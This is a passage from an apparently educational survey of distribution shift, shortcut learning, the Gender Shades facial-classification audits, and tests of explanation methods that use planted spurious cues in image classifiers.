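Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, traced most of the drop to the matching itself. Ten workers give only a rough estimate of how often people in general would select a picture. Each estimate is as likely to be too high as too low, but choosing pictures by their estimates skews the errors in one direction. They compare this to matching a pile of fair coins to a pile of rigged coins that always land heads. If we flip every coin ten times, about one fair coin in a thousand lands heads every time. Those coins have the same record as the rigged ones, but will land heads only about half the time in later flips.

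Suppose workers select clear pictures 90% of the time and unclear ones 60% of the time. Suppose also that 90% of the pictures in the old test set are clear, because its creators had already filtered it, while only 30% of those in the unfiltered Flickr pool are. We take 1,000 pictures from each and look at those that exactly eight of ten workers selected. A clear picture has a 19.4% chance of being selected by exactly eight workers, and an unclear one has a 12.1% chance.

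| | Clear pictures with 8 of 10 | Unclear pictures with 8 of 10 | True selection frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old test set | 174 of 900 | 12 of 100 | 88% |
| Flickr pool | 58 of 300 | 85 of 700 | 72% |

All these pictures have a measured frequency of 80%. But most of the Flickr pictures are unclear ones whose measured frequency came out too high by chance, so replacing an old picture with a Flickr picture with the same measured frequency usually makes the test harder.

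More workers would reduce the problem but not remove it. In a simple mathematical model of the selection, Engstrom and colleagues show that the true frequencies in the new set are a mixture, in which a share n/(n + c) follows the old test set and the rest follows the unfiltered pool. Here n is the number of workers per picture, and c is larger when the pictures differ less from one another. If c is 4, the unfiltered pool contributes 29% with ten workers and 9% with forty.

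The original study's averages could not reveal this because it used the same ten judgements to choose the pictures and to check them. When Engstrom and colleagues asked 40 new workers about each picture, the average selection frequency was 85.2% for the old images and 80.7% for the new ones. They also repeated the matching on the original data with five workers per picture instead of ten, and the drop in accuracy grew from 12 to 14 points, as expected if noise was the cause.

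To measure how much of the drop this explained, they gave more weight to the new pictures with high selection frequencies, until the frequencies in the new set had the same spread as those in the old one. When they used the 40 workers' judgements directly, the average drop fell from 11.7 points to 5.7. Forty judgements are still noisy, so they also fitted a statistical model that estimates the true frequencies behind the measured ones. This reduced the drop to 3.6 points, with a margin of error of 1.5.

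The systematic bias in this case was therefore mostly in the measurement, not in the classifiers. The remaining 3.6 points of the drop have several possible causes. Some workers select pictures more readily than others, which adds noise that the correction ignores. Two groups of workers, several years apart, had also approved the old images, while only the later group had approved the new ones. A real difference between the photos, or some adaptive overfitting, could account for the rest. After the correction, a one-point gain on the old set corresponded to a gain of 1.01 points (plus or minus 0.09) on the new one, so later models no longer had a clear advantage, but had no clear disadvantage either.

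These results don't rule out shortcuts in ImageNet classifiers, because the new photos came from the same website through much the same procedure and probably contain the same cues. Rebuilding a test set is therefore a poor way to look for shortcuts, though it is a good way to look for adaptive overfitting.

### Accuracy that rises on both test sets

The near-perfect ranking turned out to be common. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained and tested more than 3,000 models, from logistic regressions to large neural networks, and plotted each model's accuracy on a matched test set against its accuracy on a shifted one. After they converted the accuracies with the inverse of Φ, the points often fell close to a straight line. The line accounted for 99.6% of the variation between 219 models on the new ImageNet test set, and 98.4% of the variation between 162 models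 on satellite photos taken in later years. More training data, longer training or different settings moved a model along the same line.

Such a line predicts a shifted score but doesn't explain why it is lower. Miller and colleagues investigated this on CIFAR-10 using models trained only on ImageNet, which contains the same kinds of objects. These models could not have learned the peculiarities of CIFAR-10's training images. They still scored lower on a rebuilt version of CIFAR-10 than on the original, but the drop was smaller than for models trained on CIFAR-10. This suggests that part of the usual drop comes from training on CIFAR-10 and part from harder images.

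The line did not appear everywhere. On Camelyon17, a collection of tissue slides, models with 95% accuracy on the matched test set scored from about 50% (chance) to 95% at a new hospital. Much of the shift comes from differences in how hospitals stain and scan the slides. The spread narrowed when the researchers trained on heavily altered copies of the images, as we would expect if some models had relied on staining. But the relation can be weak without a spurious cue. When random noise was added to CIFAR-10's test images, the line accounted for only 44% of the variation. The figure rose to 93% when the noise had the same statistical structure as the images.

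### The pattern a shortcut should produce

If models differ mainly in how much they rely on a shortcut, those with higher accuracy on matched data should have lower accuracy on shifted data where the shortcut misleads, because they rely on it more. Of the two newsgroups classifiers, for example, the one that used the header words was better on posts and worse on web pages. Researchers usually find instead that models with higher matched accuracy also have higher shifted accuracy, so many have concluded that harmful shortcuts are rare in practice.

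Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) object in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* that a shifted test set is usually a mixture, and that pooling its parts can hide the reversal. Suppose that snow matches the animal in 95% of the matched photos and in 800 of 1,000 shifted ones, and that one model ignores the snow while another partly relies on it.

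| Model | Matched test set | All shifted photos | 800 where snow matches | 200 where it misleads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores snow | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Partly relies on snow | 89.4% | 81.6% | 92% | 40% |

The second model looks better on both test sets, although its accuracy is only half as high in the photos where snow misleads.

In real data, nobody knows in advance which photos those are. Salaudeen and colleagues therefore trained between 710 and 4,200 models for each task and recorded which shifted examples each model got right. They then searched for the subset of a given size with the lowest correlation between matched and shifted accuracy. They ran the search on some models and checked the result on others, so the pattern could not just reflect quirks of the models used in the search. The table shows the largest subsets they found with a correlation of about −0.3 or lower.

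| Task | Shifted examples | Largest subset with a reversed relation |
|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 71,433 | 55,000 (77%) |
| Toxic comments | 52,823 | 25,000 (47%) |
| Tissue slides, one of two new hospitals | 146,722 | 60,000 (41%) |
| Wildlife photos | 6,122 | 1,500 (25%) |
| Objects in sketches | 3,929 | 250 (6%) |

For the X-rays, the correlation was 0.86 over all the images and −0.60 in the subset. It stayed strongly positive in random subsets of the same data. It was weak in the examples that models most often got wrong, so the search had not simply collected the hardest cases. Salaudeen and colleagues conclude in their preprint that the positive relation is "often" an artefact of pooling, but in the published abstract they write only that it can be.

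According to MIT LIDS's *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine learning metrics*, a news article about the study, some of the best models at one hospital were the worst on up to 75% of patients at another. But a correlation measures how consistent a relation is, not how large the differences are. If a better model loses one point on the 55,000 X-rays, it has to gain more than 3.3 points on the other 16,433 to score higher overall. Since the overall relation was strongly positive, the losses on the 55,000 were probably small compared with the gains on the rest.

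It is also unclear how much of the reversal comes from shortcuts. The wildlife subset contained more half-hidden animals and infrared pictures, and the X-ray subset contained more patients with certain conditions of the lung lining. These similarities suggest a common cause but don't identify a cue. Hospitals might label those conditions differently. A model that learned the training hospitals' labels more accurately would then disagree more often with the new hospital's labels, and the relation would reverse without any shortcut. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, show that noisy data can also reverse the relation when the inputs contain many irrelevant features.

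Models can keep the same ranking on both test sets and still rely on a shortcut, even when pooling hides nothing. If they all rely on the same shortcut to the same degree, they all lose accuracy on shifted data, but the more capable ones still score higher on both sets. Comparing models reveals a shortcut only if some rely on it less than others.

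## Gender classifiers whose errors fell on one group

Salaudeen and colleagues had to search for the examples obscured by an average, but Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) had a good idea in advance of who might be affected. In *Gender Shades*, they tested commercial services that guess a person's gender from a photo of their face, and found a large gap in error rates between people with darker and lighter skin. Error rates alone can't explain what caused the gap, and later studies have reached different conclusions about it.

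### Three services and 1,270 politicians

Lighter-skinned people made up 79.6% of IJB-A and 86.2% of Adience, two existing test collections. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore built a more balanced collection, the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark, from official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. A dermatologist assigned each person one of the six Fitzpatrick skin types, a scale doctors use to assess the risk of skin cancer. Types I to III counted as lighter and types IV to VI as darker. The gender labels, "female" and "male", came from names, titles and appearance.

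"Gender Shades" tested gender classification services from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ in April and May 2017. The table gives the share of each group that the services misclassified.

| Group | Share of photos | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darker women | 21.3% | 20.8% | 34.5% | 34.7% |
| Darker men | 25.0% | 6.0% | 0.7% | 12.0% |
| Lighter women | 23.3% | 1.7% | 6.0% | 7.1% |
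| Lighter men | 30.3% | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| Everyone | 100% | 6.3% | 10.0% | 12.1% |

An overall accuracy of 87.9% to 93.7% gives no hint that two of the services got more than a third of the darker women wrong. For IBM, the average works out as

0.213 × 34.7 + 0.250 × 12.0 + 0.233 × 7.1 + 0.303 × 0.3 = 12.1

The first term is 7.4, so about a fifth of the people account for 61% of the errors. The disparity would be even harder to see in the average for a less balanced collection such as IJB-A, where only 4.4% of the people are darker women and 59.4% are lighter men. If each group's error rate stayed the same, that mix would lower IBM's overall error to 5.1% and Microsoft's to 2.2%.

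Splitting the results by one attribute at a time would also have understated the problem. IBM's error rate was 20.3% for all women and 22.4% for all darker-skinned people.

The services were black boxes in a stricter sense than most of the classifiers in the earlier cases. DeGrave and colleagues, for example, had trained their own COVID-19 networks, so they knew the training data and could inspect the weights. Buolamwini and Gebru could only submit photos and read the results. The companies did not disclose their training data or report accuracy on any standard benchmark. Microsoft and Face++ returned only a label, while IBM added a confidence score. Outsiders therefore couldn't use a method like LRP, which needs the network's internals, or check for overfitting with a test set matched to the training data.

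### What each possible cause would predict

The errors may have occurred because the companies trained their services on too few photos of dark-skinned women. If so, the services generalised poorly to these women, and training on more photos of them should reduce the errors. This explanation doesn't identify which features of the faces led to the errors.

Another possible explanation is a shortcut: a service might treat short hair or a lack of make-up as a sign of a man. If so, it should also misclassify light-skinned women with short hair, and changing only the hair should change its output. The shortcut could easily occur together with a shortage of training photos of dark-skinned women, since a collection of celebrity portraits may contain few of them and few women with short hair.

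Photo quality might also have caused the gap, because the European portraits tended to have higher resolution and less variation in pose than the African ones. If it did, the gap should disappear among photos taken under the same conditions. Buolamwini and Gebru checked this with the 437 South African portraits, which had consistent lighting and included people with lighter and darker skin. The services still misclassified 23.8% to 36.0% of the darker-skinned women in these portraits and none of the lighter-skinned women.

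Differences between parliaments therefore can't be the main cause. Exposure is harder to rule out. Default camera settings often suit lighter skin, so the same camera may record less detail in a darker face. Buolamwini and Gebru thought the lighting in the South African photos was good enough to set this explanation aside. They suggested that darker skin might correlate with facial shapes, or ways of presenting gender, that were rare in the training data.

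The auditors had no means of testing what caused the errors. Even so, *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026) describes their result as a failure rooted partly in imbalanced training data. *Understanding Fairness of Gender Classification Algorithms Across Gender-Race Groups* (2020) more accurately says that the audit did not investigate the cause.

### Making faces lighter and darker

Muthukumar, Pedapati and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding Unequal Gender Classification Accuracy from Face Images*, ran an intervention test on skin tone. Most of them worked at IBM, and they tested the August 2018 version of IBM's own Watson service. They rebuilt the parliamentary benchmark as closely as they could, with 1,204 photos. Watson correctly classified 82.5% of the darker-skinned women and at least 98.5% of each of the other three groups.

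To change the skin tone, they separated each photo into one channel for brightness and two for colour. In these portraits, the two colour channels hardly differed between light and dark skin, so they only had to change the brightness. They did this in two ways:

- The simple method finds the most common brightness among the skin pixels and shifts the brightness values by a fixed amount. If the most common value is 90 and the target is 150, it adds 60. This is fast, but some of the results look unnatural.
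- The other method, optimal transport, finds the image closest to the original in which the skin has the same spread of brightness values as a chosen target. The results look more realistic but take much longer to compute, so the researchers used only ten targets.

They then compared Watson's original output with its average output for the altered versions.

| | Photos | Simple shift | Optimal transport |
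|---|---|---|---|
| Darker women classified correctly only after lightening | 212 | 5 | 9 |
| Lighter women misclassified only after darkening | 296 | 0 | 2 |

Muthukumar and colleagues conclude that skin tone by itself has a minimal effect. The second row strongly supports this, because darkening a lighter woman's face almost never caused an error. The first row is less clear. Nine is a small share of the 212 women, but Watson had misclassified only about 37 of them (its accuracy was 82.5%), so lightening corrected up to a quarter of the errors. Even without those nine, the error rate would be about 13%, compared with 1.5% for lighter women. Skin tone may therefore have contributed to the gap, but most of it must have come from something else.

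A different decision threshold wouldn't have closed the gap either. Watson gave each face a score between 0 and 1 for "male" and classified it as male if the score was above 0.5. Nearly all the darker women had scores close to 0 or 1, so few of the mistakes were near the threshold.

The result applies to one service after an update. The 2017 version made about twice as many errors on darker women, and some of those may have depended on skin tone. The test is also weak evidence about exposure, because brightening a photo can't restore detail that the camera never recorded.

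A classifier's insensitivity to skin tone does not show that its training data were adequate. A collection with few dark-skinned women has few examples of their facial features and hairstyles, as well as of their skin tone. Muthukumar and colleagues found that Watson was already nearly insensitive to skin tone, but they still recommended more diverse training data.

### Hair, lips and make-up

They noticed that most of the misclassified darker women had short hair, so they labelled all the women in their collection by hair length.

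| | Darker women | Lighter women |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with short hair | 75% | 90% |
| Accuracy with long hair | 92% | 99.5% |
| Share with short hair | 72% | 46% |

Watson did worse on short hair in both groups, as a shortcut would predict. But hair length explains only a small part of the gap between the groups. If the darker women had short hair as rarely as the lighter women, their accuracy would be 0.46 × 75 + 0.54 × 92, or about 84%. With their actual hair lengths, the same sum gives about 80%, and for lighter women it gives 95%. So different hair lengths account for about 4 of the 15 points. (The published figures don't fit together exactly, since these averages are lower than Watson's overall accuracy for each group.)

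Muthukumar and colleagues also cropped the photos to show only the face. They could not do this with Watson, so they trained simpler classifiers on features that existing networks extracted from the cropped faces. With one set of features, accuracy was 80.6% for lighter women and 66.3% for darker women. With another, the gap was 15 or 20 points, depending on a setting. A gap can therefore arise without any information about hair, though Watson may still have used hair when it was visible.

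To find out which parts of a face mattered, they trained another network and applied an explanation method that looks for a small part of the picture sufficient to produce the same answer. It selected the lips, eyes and cheeks for women, and the nose and forehead for men. They suspect that make-up was partly responsible, since the network had learned from photos of celebrities. But as with the fox's ear, highlighting the mouth doesn't show whether its shape or its lipstick mattered. The network was also only a stand-in for Watson, whose internals the researchers could not inspect.

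In *Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms*, Balakrishnan, Xiong and colleagues (2020) generated artificial faces to vary hair as well as skin tone. They made 1,000 sets of eight faces, one for each combination of lighter or darker skin, shorter or longer hair, and male or female appearance. Because a generator may change more than intended, human annotators rated every picture for gender, skin tone, hair length, age, make-up, facial hair and smiling. The researchers dropped unrealistic and ambiguous faces, as well as children and teenagers, leaving 5,335 pictures.

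Balakrishnan and colleagues tested two networks that they had trained themselves, one on celebrity photos and one on a more balanced collection. On parliamentary portraits, both networks made most of their errors on darker-skinned women, as the commercial services had. On the artificial faces, skin tone had a negligible effect once they accounted for the other ratings. Error rates were higher for women with shorter hair, whatever their skin tone, and make-up, facial hair and age also affected them. Balakrishnan and colleagues think the portraits made an effect of hair length look like an effect of skin tone, because few of the lighter-skinned women in them had short hair. They recommend more training photos of short-haired women and long-haired men of all races.

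This gives hair a larger role than the cropped photos did. The two results are compatible, since hair can cause errors in every group without being the main reason the groups differ. The artificial faces may also have made the group difference look too small. When the generator turned a dark-skinned man into a woman, it tended to add earrings, which could have helped the networks classify dark-skinned women correctly. And if only the skin changes, the test leaves out any facial features that tend to accompany darker skin in real people.

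Both studies came from companies with an interest in the subject. The second was by researchers affiliated with Amazon, which sold a service of this kind.

### The same services in August 2018

In *Actionable Auditing*, Raji and Buolamwini (2019) retested the three services in August 2018, after all three companies had released new versions. The error rate for darker women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points, and the overall error rate by 5.7 to 8.3 points. The table shows the difference in error rate between the worst and best groups.

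| Service | May 2017 | August 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8 points | 1.5 points |
| Face++ | 33.7 points | 3.6 points |
| IBM | 34.4 points | 16.7 points |

Microsoft's new version classified nearly all of the original portraits correctly, so the portraits must have contained enough information for a good classifier. Poor photos may still have made the task harder for the older versions.

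The improvement is weaker evidence about the training data. IBM and Microsoft both emphasised data in their announcements, but neither published enough detail for outsiders to separate the effect of new photos from that of other changes. Adding photos doesn't always close a gap. In *Analysis of Gender Inequality In Face Recognition Accuracy* (2020), Albiero, Krishnapriya and colleagues studied the related task of deciding whether two photos show the same person. They found that accuracy remained lower for women even after training on equal numbers of men and women.

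The companies may also have improved more on this benchmark than on faces in general. The auditors had not shared their photos, but anyone could collect much the same portraits from the parliaments' websites, as Muthukumar and colleagues had done. Testing the classifiers on a different balanced collection would show how much they had improved on other faces.

Two companies that the first audit had not covered did much worse than Microsoft and Face++. Raji and Buolamwini report that Amazon's service misclassified 31.4% of the darker women, although its overall error rate was 8.7%. Kairos, a smaller company, misclassified 22.5% of the darker women and had an overall error rate of 6.6%.

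The measured error rate also depends on which answers are counted. IBM had announced an error rate of 3.5% for darker women on its own copy of the benchmark, while the second audit found 17.0%. IBM had counted only answers with a confidence above 99%.

These figures are eight years old. IBM withdrew from the facial recognition market in 2020, and the other results may not hold for current services. More recently, *Skin Tone in the Wild* (2026) used an automatic classifier to sort the faces in several widely used datasets into ten skin tones. None of the datasets, including those designed for fairness tests, had a significant share of the five darkest tones. A developer who relies on such data could still build a classifier with the same fault and fail to notice it.

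### Choosing the groups and counting the errors

The audits could find only gaps between groups that someone had chosen to compare. They recorded gender as female or male, as the services did, so they couldn't measure errors on anyone else. *Fairness through Feedback* (2025) cites a 2019 study in which commercial services did consistently worse on transgender people and could not classify non-binary people.

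More groups would reveal more, but each would contain fewer people. The usual approximate 95% confidence interval for an error rate p among n people is

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

The original benchmark included about 271 darker-skinned women, and IBM's error rate for them was 34.7%. The 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.347 × 0.653/271), or 5.7 percentage points, so the interval runs from about 29% to 40%. The interval is wide, but even its lower end is far above the 0.3% error rate for lighter-skinned men.

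The South African portraits included only about 27 lighter women, and no service misclassified any of them. The formula then gives a margin of zero, which is clearly wrong. A service with a true error rate of 10% would still have about a 6% chance (0.9²⁷) of classifying all 27 correctly, so the result is compatible with error rates from zero to 10%. It is still good evidence of a difference between the groups. If Microsoft's service had misclassified lighter women as often as it did darker women there (23.8%), the chance of it making no mistakes would have been less than one in a thousand.

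Groups of this size are hard to avoid once an audit considers more attributes. Dividing the four groups further by two hair lengths, two levels of make-up and three age bands would produce 48 groups, with an average of 26 people in each.

Equal error rates would not prove that a service uses the right features either. Suppose that 90% of women have long hair and 90% of men have short hair, whatever their skin tone. A classifier that uses only hair length would then have an error rate of 10% in all four groups. It would pass an audit by skin type and gender, yet misclassify every woman with short hair and every man with long hair. The parliamentary portraits would be a poor test for errors on men with long hair, because all the men in Muthukumar and colleagues' copy of the benchmark had short hair.

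## Planted cues as a test of explanation methods

Nobody outside the companies knows what the 2017 gender classifiers relied on, so nobody can check whether an explanation of their errors is right. Researchers avoid this problem by planting a cue in the training data. Ribeiro and colleagues used snow as the cue, and 25 of their 27 students mentioned it after seeing the explanations. *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) uses planted cues to test whether explanations help people who do not know which cue to look for.

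### Building classifiers with a known fault

They trained networks on three tasks: estimating bone age from hand X-rays, grading arthritis in knee X-rays, and recognising ten breeds of dog. In each task they altered the training images of one class by adding a small hospital tag, adding vertical stripes, or blurring the background. In the hand X-rays, for example, they put the tag (the letters "MGH") on the images of children in the "pre-puberty" class.

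A network trained on such images will probably learn the cue, but this needs checking. The researchers used a *spurious score*, which repeats an intervention test over a whole set of images. They took cue-free images that the network did not assign to the altered class, added the cue, and measured the share that switched to that class. Suppose a network assigns 150 of 200 untagged hand X-rays to classes other than "pre-puberty". If 135 of those switch to "pre-puberty" when the tag is added, the score is 135/150, or 0.9.

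A network counted as "spurious" if its score was above 0.85 for one of the cues, and as "normal" if its score was below 0.1 for every cue and class. A classifier that relies only partly on a cue, as the horse classifier probably did, could score between these limits. The experiment therefore covers severe faults, which should be the easiest to find.

With both kinds of network available, the researchers could make three comparisons:

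- **Known cue.** They compared a spurious model's explanation of an image containing the cue with an ideal explanation that highlights only the cue. A high similarity is good.
- **Cue absent.** They compared the explanations that a spurious and a normal model produce for images without the cue. If these look the same, someone who inspects only such images has no reason to become suspicious.
- **False alarm.** They compared the two models' explanations of images that contain the cue. If these look the same, the normal model seems to rely on a cue that it ignores.

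### Maps that highlight a tag the model ignores

Adebayo and colleagues tested four kinds of attribution map. The simplest shows the gradient, or how strongly the output responds to a tiny change in each pixel. SmoothGrad averages the gradients of 50 noisy copies of the image. Integrated gradients adds up the gradients along a path from a black image to the real one. Guided backpropagation discards negative signals as it works backwards through the network.

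To compare two maps, they used the structural similarity index, which is 1 for identical pictures and close to 0 for unrelated ones. They treated 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high. The table shows the results for the hand X-rays.

| Comparison | Cue | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known cue | Tag | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
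| Known cue | Blur | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| Cue absent | Tag | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| Cue absent | Blur | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.64 |
| False alarm | Tag | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| False alarm | Blur | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.51 |

The spurious models' maps highlighted the tag fairly well when the image contained it, but they largely failed on the blur. (A table in the paper's appendix gives much higher values, from 0.49 to 0.92, for what seems to be the same comparison, but the main text agrees with the lower ones.) Even a map that highlighted the whole background would not show that the background's sharpness was what mattered.

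The results for images without the cue are harder to interpret. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps showed no sign of the problem when the tag was missing. By their own scale, though, values of 0.35 to 0.39 mean that the spurious and normal models' maps were only weakly alike. Their conclusion still seems reasonable, because nobody could infer from two different noisy maps that a hospital tag was the cause. An auditor also usually has no normal model for comparison.

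False alarms are a more serious problem for anyone who treats a highlighted region as proof that the model relies on it. The researchers also compared the normal models' maps of tagged images with the ideal map for a model that relies on the tag. The similarity ranged from 0.41 to 0.81 across the three tasks, even though adding the tag rarely changed these models' answers. In the dog photos, the normal models' gradient maps matched the tag slightly better (0.76) than those of the models that relied on it (0.71).

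One possible reason is that a sharp tag slightly affects the output without changing the predicted class. Earlier research also found that maps from guided backpropagation and similar methods hardly depend on a network's later layers, so they may look much the same whatever the network has learned. This could explain why guided backpropagation scored highest for tagged images whether or not the model relied on the tag. Lapuschkin and colleagues were right to cut the copyright tag out of a horse photo, because the highlighting alone could have been a false alarm.

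### Testing a concept instead of a pixel

TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors) measures how much a class depends on a concept that the user chooses, such as "hospital tag". The user collects images that show the concept and images that do not. A linear classifier then learns to separate the network's internal representations of the two sets, and its weights form a vector *v* for the concept. For an image *x*, the sensitivity of a class to the concept is

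sensitivity = ∇h(x) · v

where ∇h(x) is the gradient of the class's output with respect to the internal representation. For example, suppose the representation consists of two numbers, and the "pre-puberty" output has the gradient (0.5, 3). If the vector for "wrist" is (1, 0) and the vector for "tag" is (0, 1), the sensitivities are 0.5 and 3. The class depends much more on the tag.

For the hand X-rays, Adebayo and colleagues used TCAV to test for the planted cues and for six parts of the hand that radiologists inspect. TCAV detected the tag and the stripes but detected the blur poorly. It gave no false positives for the normal models. When the researchers tested only the six parts of the hand, the scores of the spurious and normal models did not differ significantly, so a user who did not think to test for a tag would have seen nothing unusual.

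Users could avoid guessing by cutting the images into segments and testing each segment as a concept. The researchers tried this, but the segmentation isolated the tag in only 25% of the images and was ineffective for the stripes and the blur.

### Ranking the training images

*Influence functions* trace an output back to the training data. They estimate how the loss on a test image *t* (a measure of how wrong the output is) would change if training had given slightly more weight to a training image *i*:

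influence of i on t = −∇ℓ(t)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(i)

Here ∇ℓ is the gradient of an image's loss with respect to the model's weights, and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. A negative value means the training image helped the model classify the test image. These estimates can be inaccurate for deep networks, so Adebayo and colleagues calculated them for a simpler model they had trained to imitate the network.

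When a model that relies on the tag is given a tagged test image, more of the top-ranked training images also have the tag, and someone looking through them might notice. But a common check on such rankings would have made a faulty model look better. The check measures the share of top-ranked images from the same class as the test image, on the assumption that a sound model should learn about a class mainly from examples of that class. Reliance on the tag raised this share, presumably because all the tagged training images belonged to one class.

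### What 200 users decided

The researchers then asked 200 people to judge dog-breed classifiers. About half had trained a machine learning model before, and 52 had no familiarity with machine learning. The participants rated whether they would recommend a model for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). Some, chosen at random, received a warning about possible spurious cues. The table shows the median ratings.

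| Explanation | Normal model, no warning | Spurious model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Spurious model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only participants who had both the warning and TCAV gave the spurious model a median rating below 3. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the methods was effective for participants without a warning.

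The explanations failed if success means rejecting the model, but they did have some effect. Without a warning, the median rating for the spurious model was 4 with no explanation and 3 with any of the three methods, and the paper marks all three results as statistically significant. With SmoothGrad and TCAV, the normal model's median stayed at 4, so people distinguished between the two models to some extent. With influence functions, both medians fell to 3, which suggests general doubt about the models.

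However, a one-point difference in these medians is weak evidence. People who were warned but given no explanation rated the spurious model higher than the normal one, though nothing they knew about the cue could justify a higher rating.

### Why snow was easier to find

The students in the husky and wolf experiment did not know the cue in advance either. Ribeiro and colleagues knew it, though, and the ten photos they chose included some with snow, so the students saw explanations of images that could reveal the fault. This resembles the known-cue comparison, in which attribution maps also detected the hospital tag.

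Snow is also easier to notice than a slight blur, and mentioning it as a possible cue is a less demanding test than advising against using a model.

An auditor who doesn't already suspect a cue has to hope that the inspected images contain it. About a fifth of the horse photos had the copyright tag, so ten photos chosen at random would include at least one tagged photo 89% of the time (1 − 0.8¹⁰). If only one photo in a hundred had the tag, the chance would be about 10%. Grouping methods such as SpRAy can make a rare cue easier to notice.

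Adebayo and colleagues advise computing attribution maps for the class that the cue accompanies. A map for "post-puberty" might not highlight a tag that the network associates with "pre-puberty".

### Information that people cannot see

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) replied in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* that explanations may contain evidence of a shortcut even when people cannot recognise it. They trained a detector to decide, from a single explanation, whether the explained model relied on a planted cue. If the detector does no better than guessing, the explanations probably contain no useful information about the shortcut.

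For each cue, they trained 100 spurious and 100 normal models. They trained the detector on the explanations from 70 models of each kind and tested it on the explanations from the other 30 of each. The pictures were simple shapes, and the cues were a small square, a stripe, or noise over the whole picture. The table gives the range of the detector's accuracy across the three cues. Guessing would score 50%.

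| Explanation | Flat shapes | Three-dimensional shapes |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution maps (integrated gradients) | 72% to 83% | 99% to 100% |
| Influential training examples | 80% to 89% | 68% to 87% |
| Extracted concepts | 71% to 74% | 57% to 72% |

The detector often succeeded on pictures that lacked the cue and belonged to a class unrelated to it. For the three-dimensional shapes, its accuracy with attribution maps was at least 98% on these pictures.

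This shows that the explanations for the two kinds of model differ, but not that an auditor could use the difference. The detector needed examples from 140 models whose faults the researchers already knew. An auditor who had 70 models with the same planted cue would know the cue, and could add it to some pictures to see whether the outputs change.

It is also unclear what the detector recognised. The researchers built artificial maps that highlighted only what an ideal model of each kind would use. The detector's accuracy on these maps was 49% for pictures from an unrelated class without the cue, as expected, since both kinds of model would use the same features there. Real maps contained something more, perhaps a side effect of training on altered pictures.

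Cardozo and colleagues also criticise the earlier similarity measures. In one of their tests, maps of pure noise scored 0.965 on the known-cue measure, compared with 1.000 for ideal maps. The problem may be smaller for real images, since Adebayo and colleagues found similarities below 0.005 between unrelated natural images. Even so, a value such as 0.65 means little without a baseline from the same kind of map.

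### Looking for the cue in the training images

An attribution map of a test image cannot highlight a cue that is missing from it. Bacha and George (2025), in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, look for the cue in the training images instead. They first measure how closely a training image *i* and a test image *t* are related:

S(i, t) = cos(∇ℓ(i), ∇ℓ(t))

This compares the directions in which the two images would change the model's weights. It is 1 if the directions are the same and −1 if they are opposite. Bacha and George then calculate how S responds to each pixel of the training image, which gives a map of the parts that were relevant to the output on the test image. They also tried influence functions, but these often selected unusual images that were hard to interpret.

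In the main example, the sheep photos used to train a sheep and cow classifier had a red square added in the corner. The classifier then often mistook sheep without the square for cows. For one such mistake, an ordinary Grad-CAM map highlighted mainly the sheep, while the map of the most influential training image highlighted the red square. Someone who didn't know about the square could have discovered it from the second map.

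A further experiment supports the method but tests an easier problem, because the cue was present in the images being inspected. The researchers added a coloured patch to between 0% and 100% of the dog photos in a training set, and used images of ships with the same patch as test images. As the share of patched dog photos rose, more of the strongest highlighting in the training images fell on the patch. Like other attribution maps, the method shows where a cue is but not what it is.

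### Sorting shortcuts into groups

SpRAy groups similar maps, but a person must decide which groups involve a shortcut. In *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups*, Achara, Manickam and colleagues (2026) train two further models to provide more information. A reference model learns the same task from data in which a suspected attribute, such as sex, hardly predicts the label. An attribute model learns to recognise the attribute.

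For each image, they divide the three models' maps into the same grid and rank the squares by relevance. They then calculate

shortcut alignment = corr(u − û, v − v̂)

where u and v are the rankings from the audited model and the attribute model, and û and v̂ are the best linear predictions of those rankings from the reference model's ranking. Suppose that the audited model and the attribute model both give high ranks to the breast region of a chest X-ray, while the reference model does not. The alignment is then high, and the breast region contributes much of it. Finally, the researchers sort the images into groups with similar patterns.

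Tests of the method used five image collections with planted correlations. One network was trained to detect fluid around the lungs, using data in which fluid was linked to sex. The shortcut regions for this network were mostly around the breast shadow or below the lungs. In a task to recognise blond hair, the network misclassified nine of the ten most typical images in one group. Of those ten images, nine showed men and eight showed people with blond hair.

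To check whether the regions mattered, the researchers covered them in the images, but the results were mixed. In the waterbird photos, this widened the accuracy gap between the best and worst groups. Changing the network's internal features worked better. Weakening the shortcut regions and strengthening the task regions inside a chest X-ray network reduced the gap from 36.9 to 24.1 percentage points and raised overall accuracy by 3.2 points. For tissue slides and skin photos, weakening the shortcut regions alone did not reliably help, perhaps because differences in staining and colour affect the whole picture.

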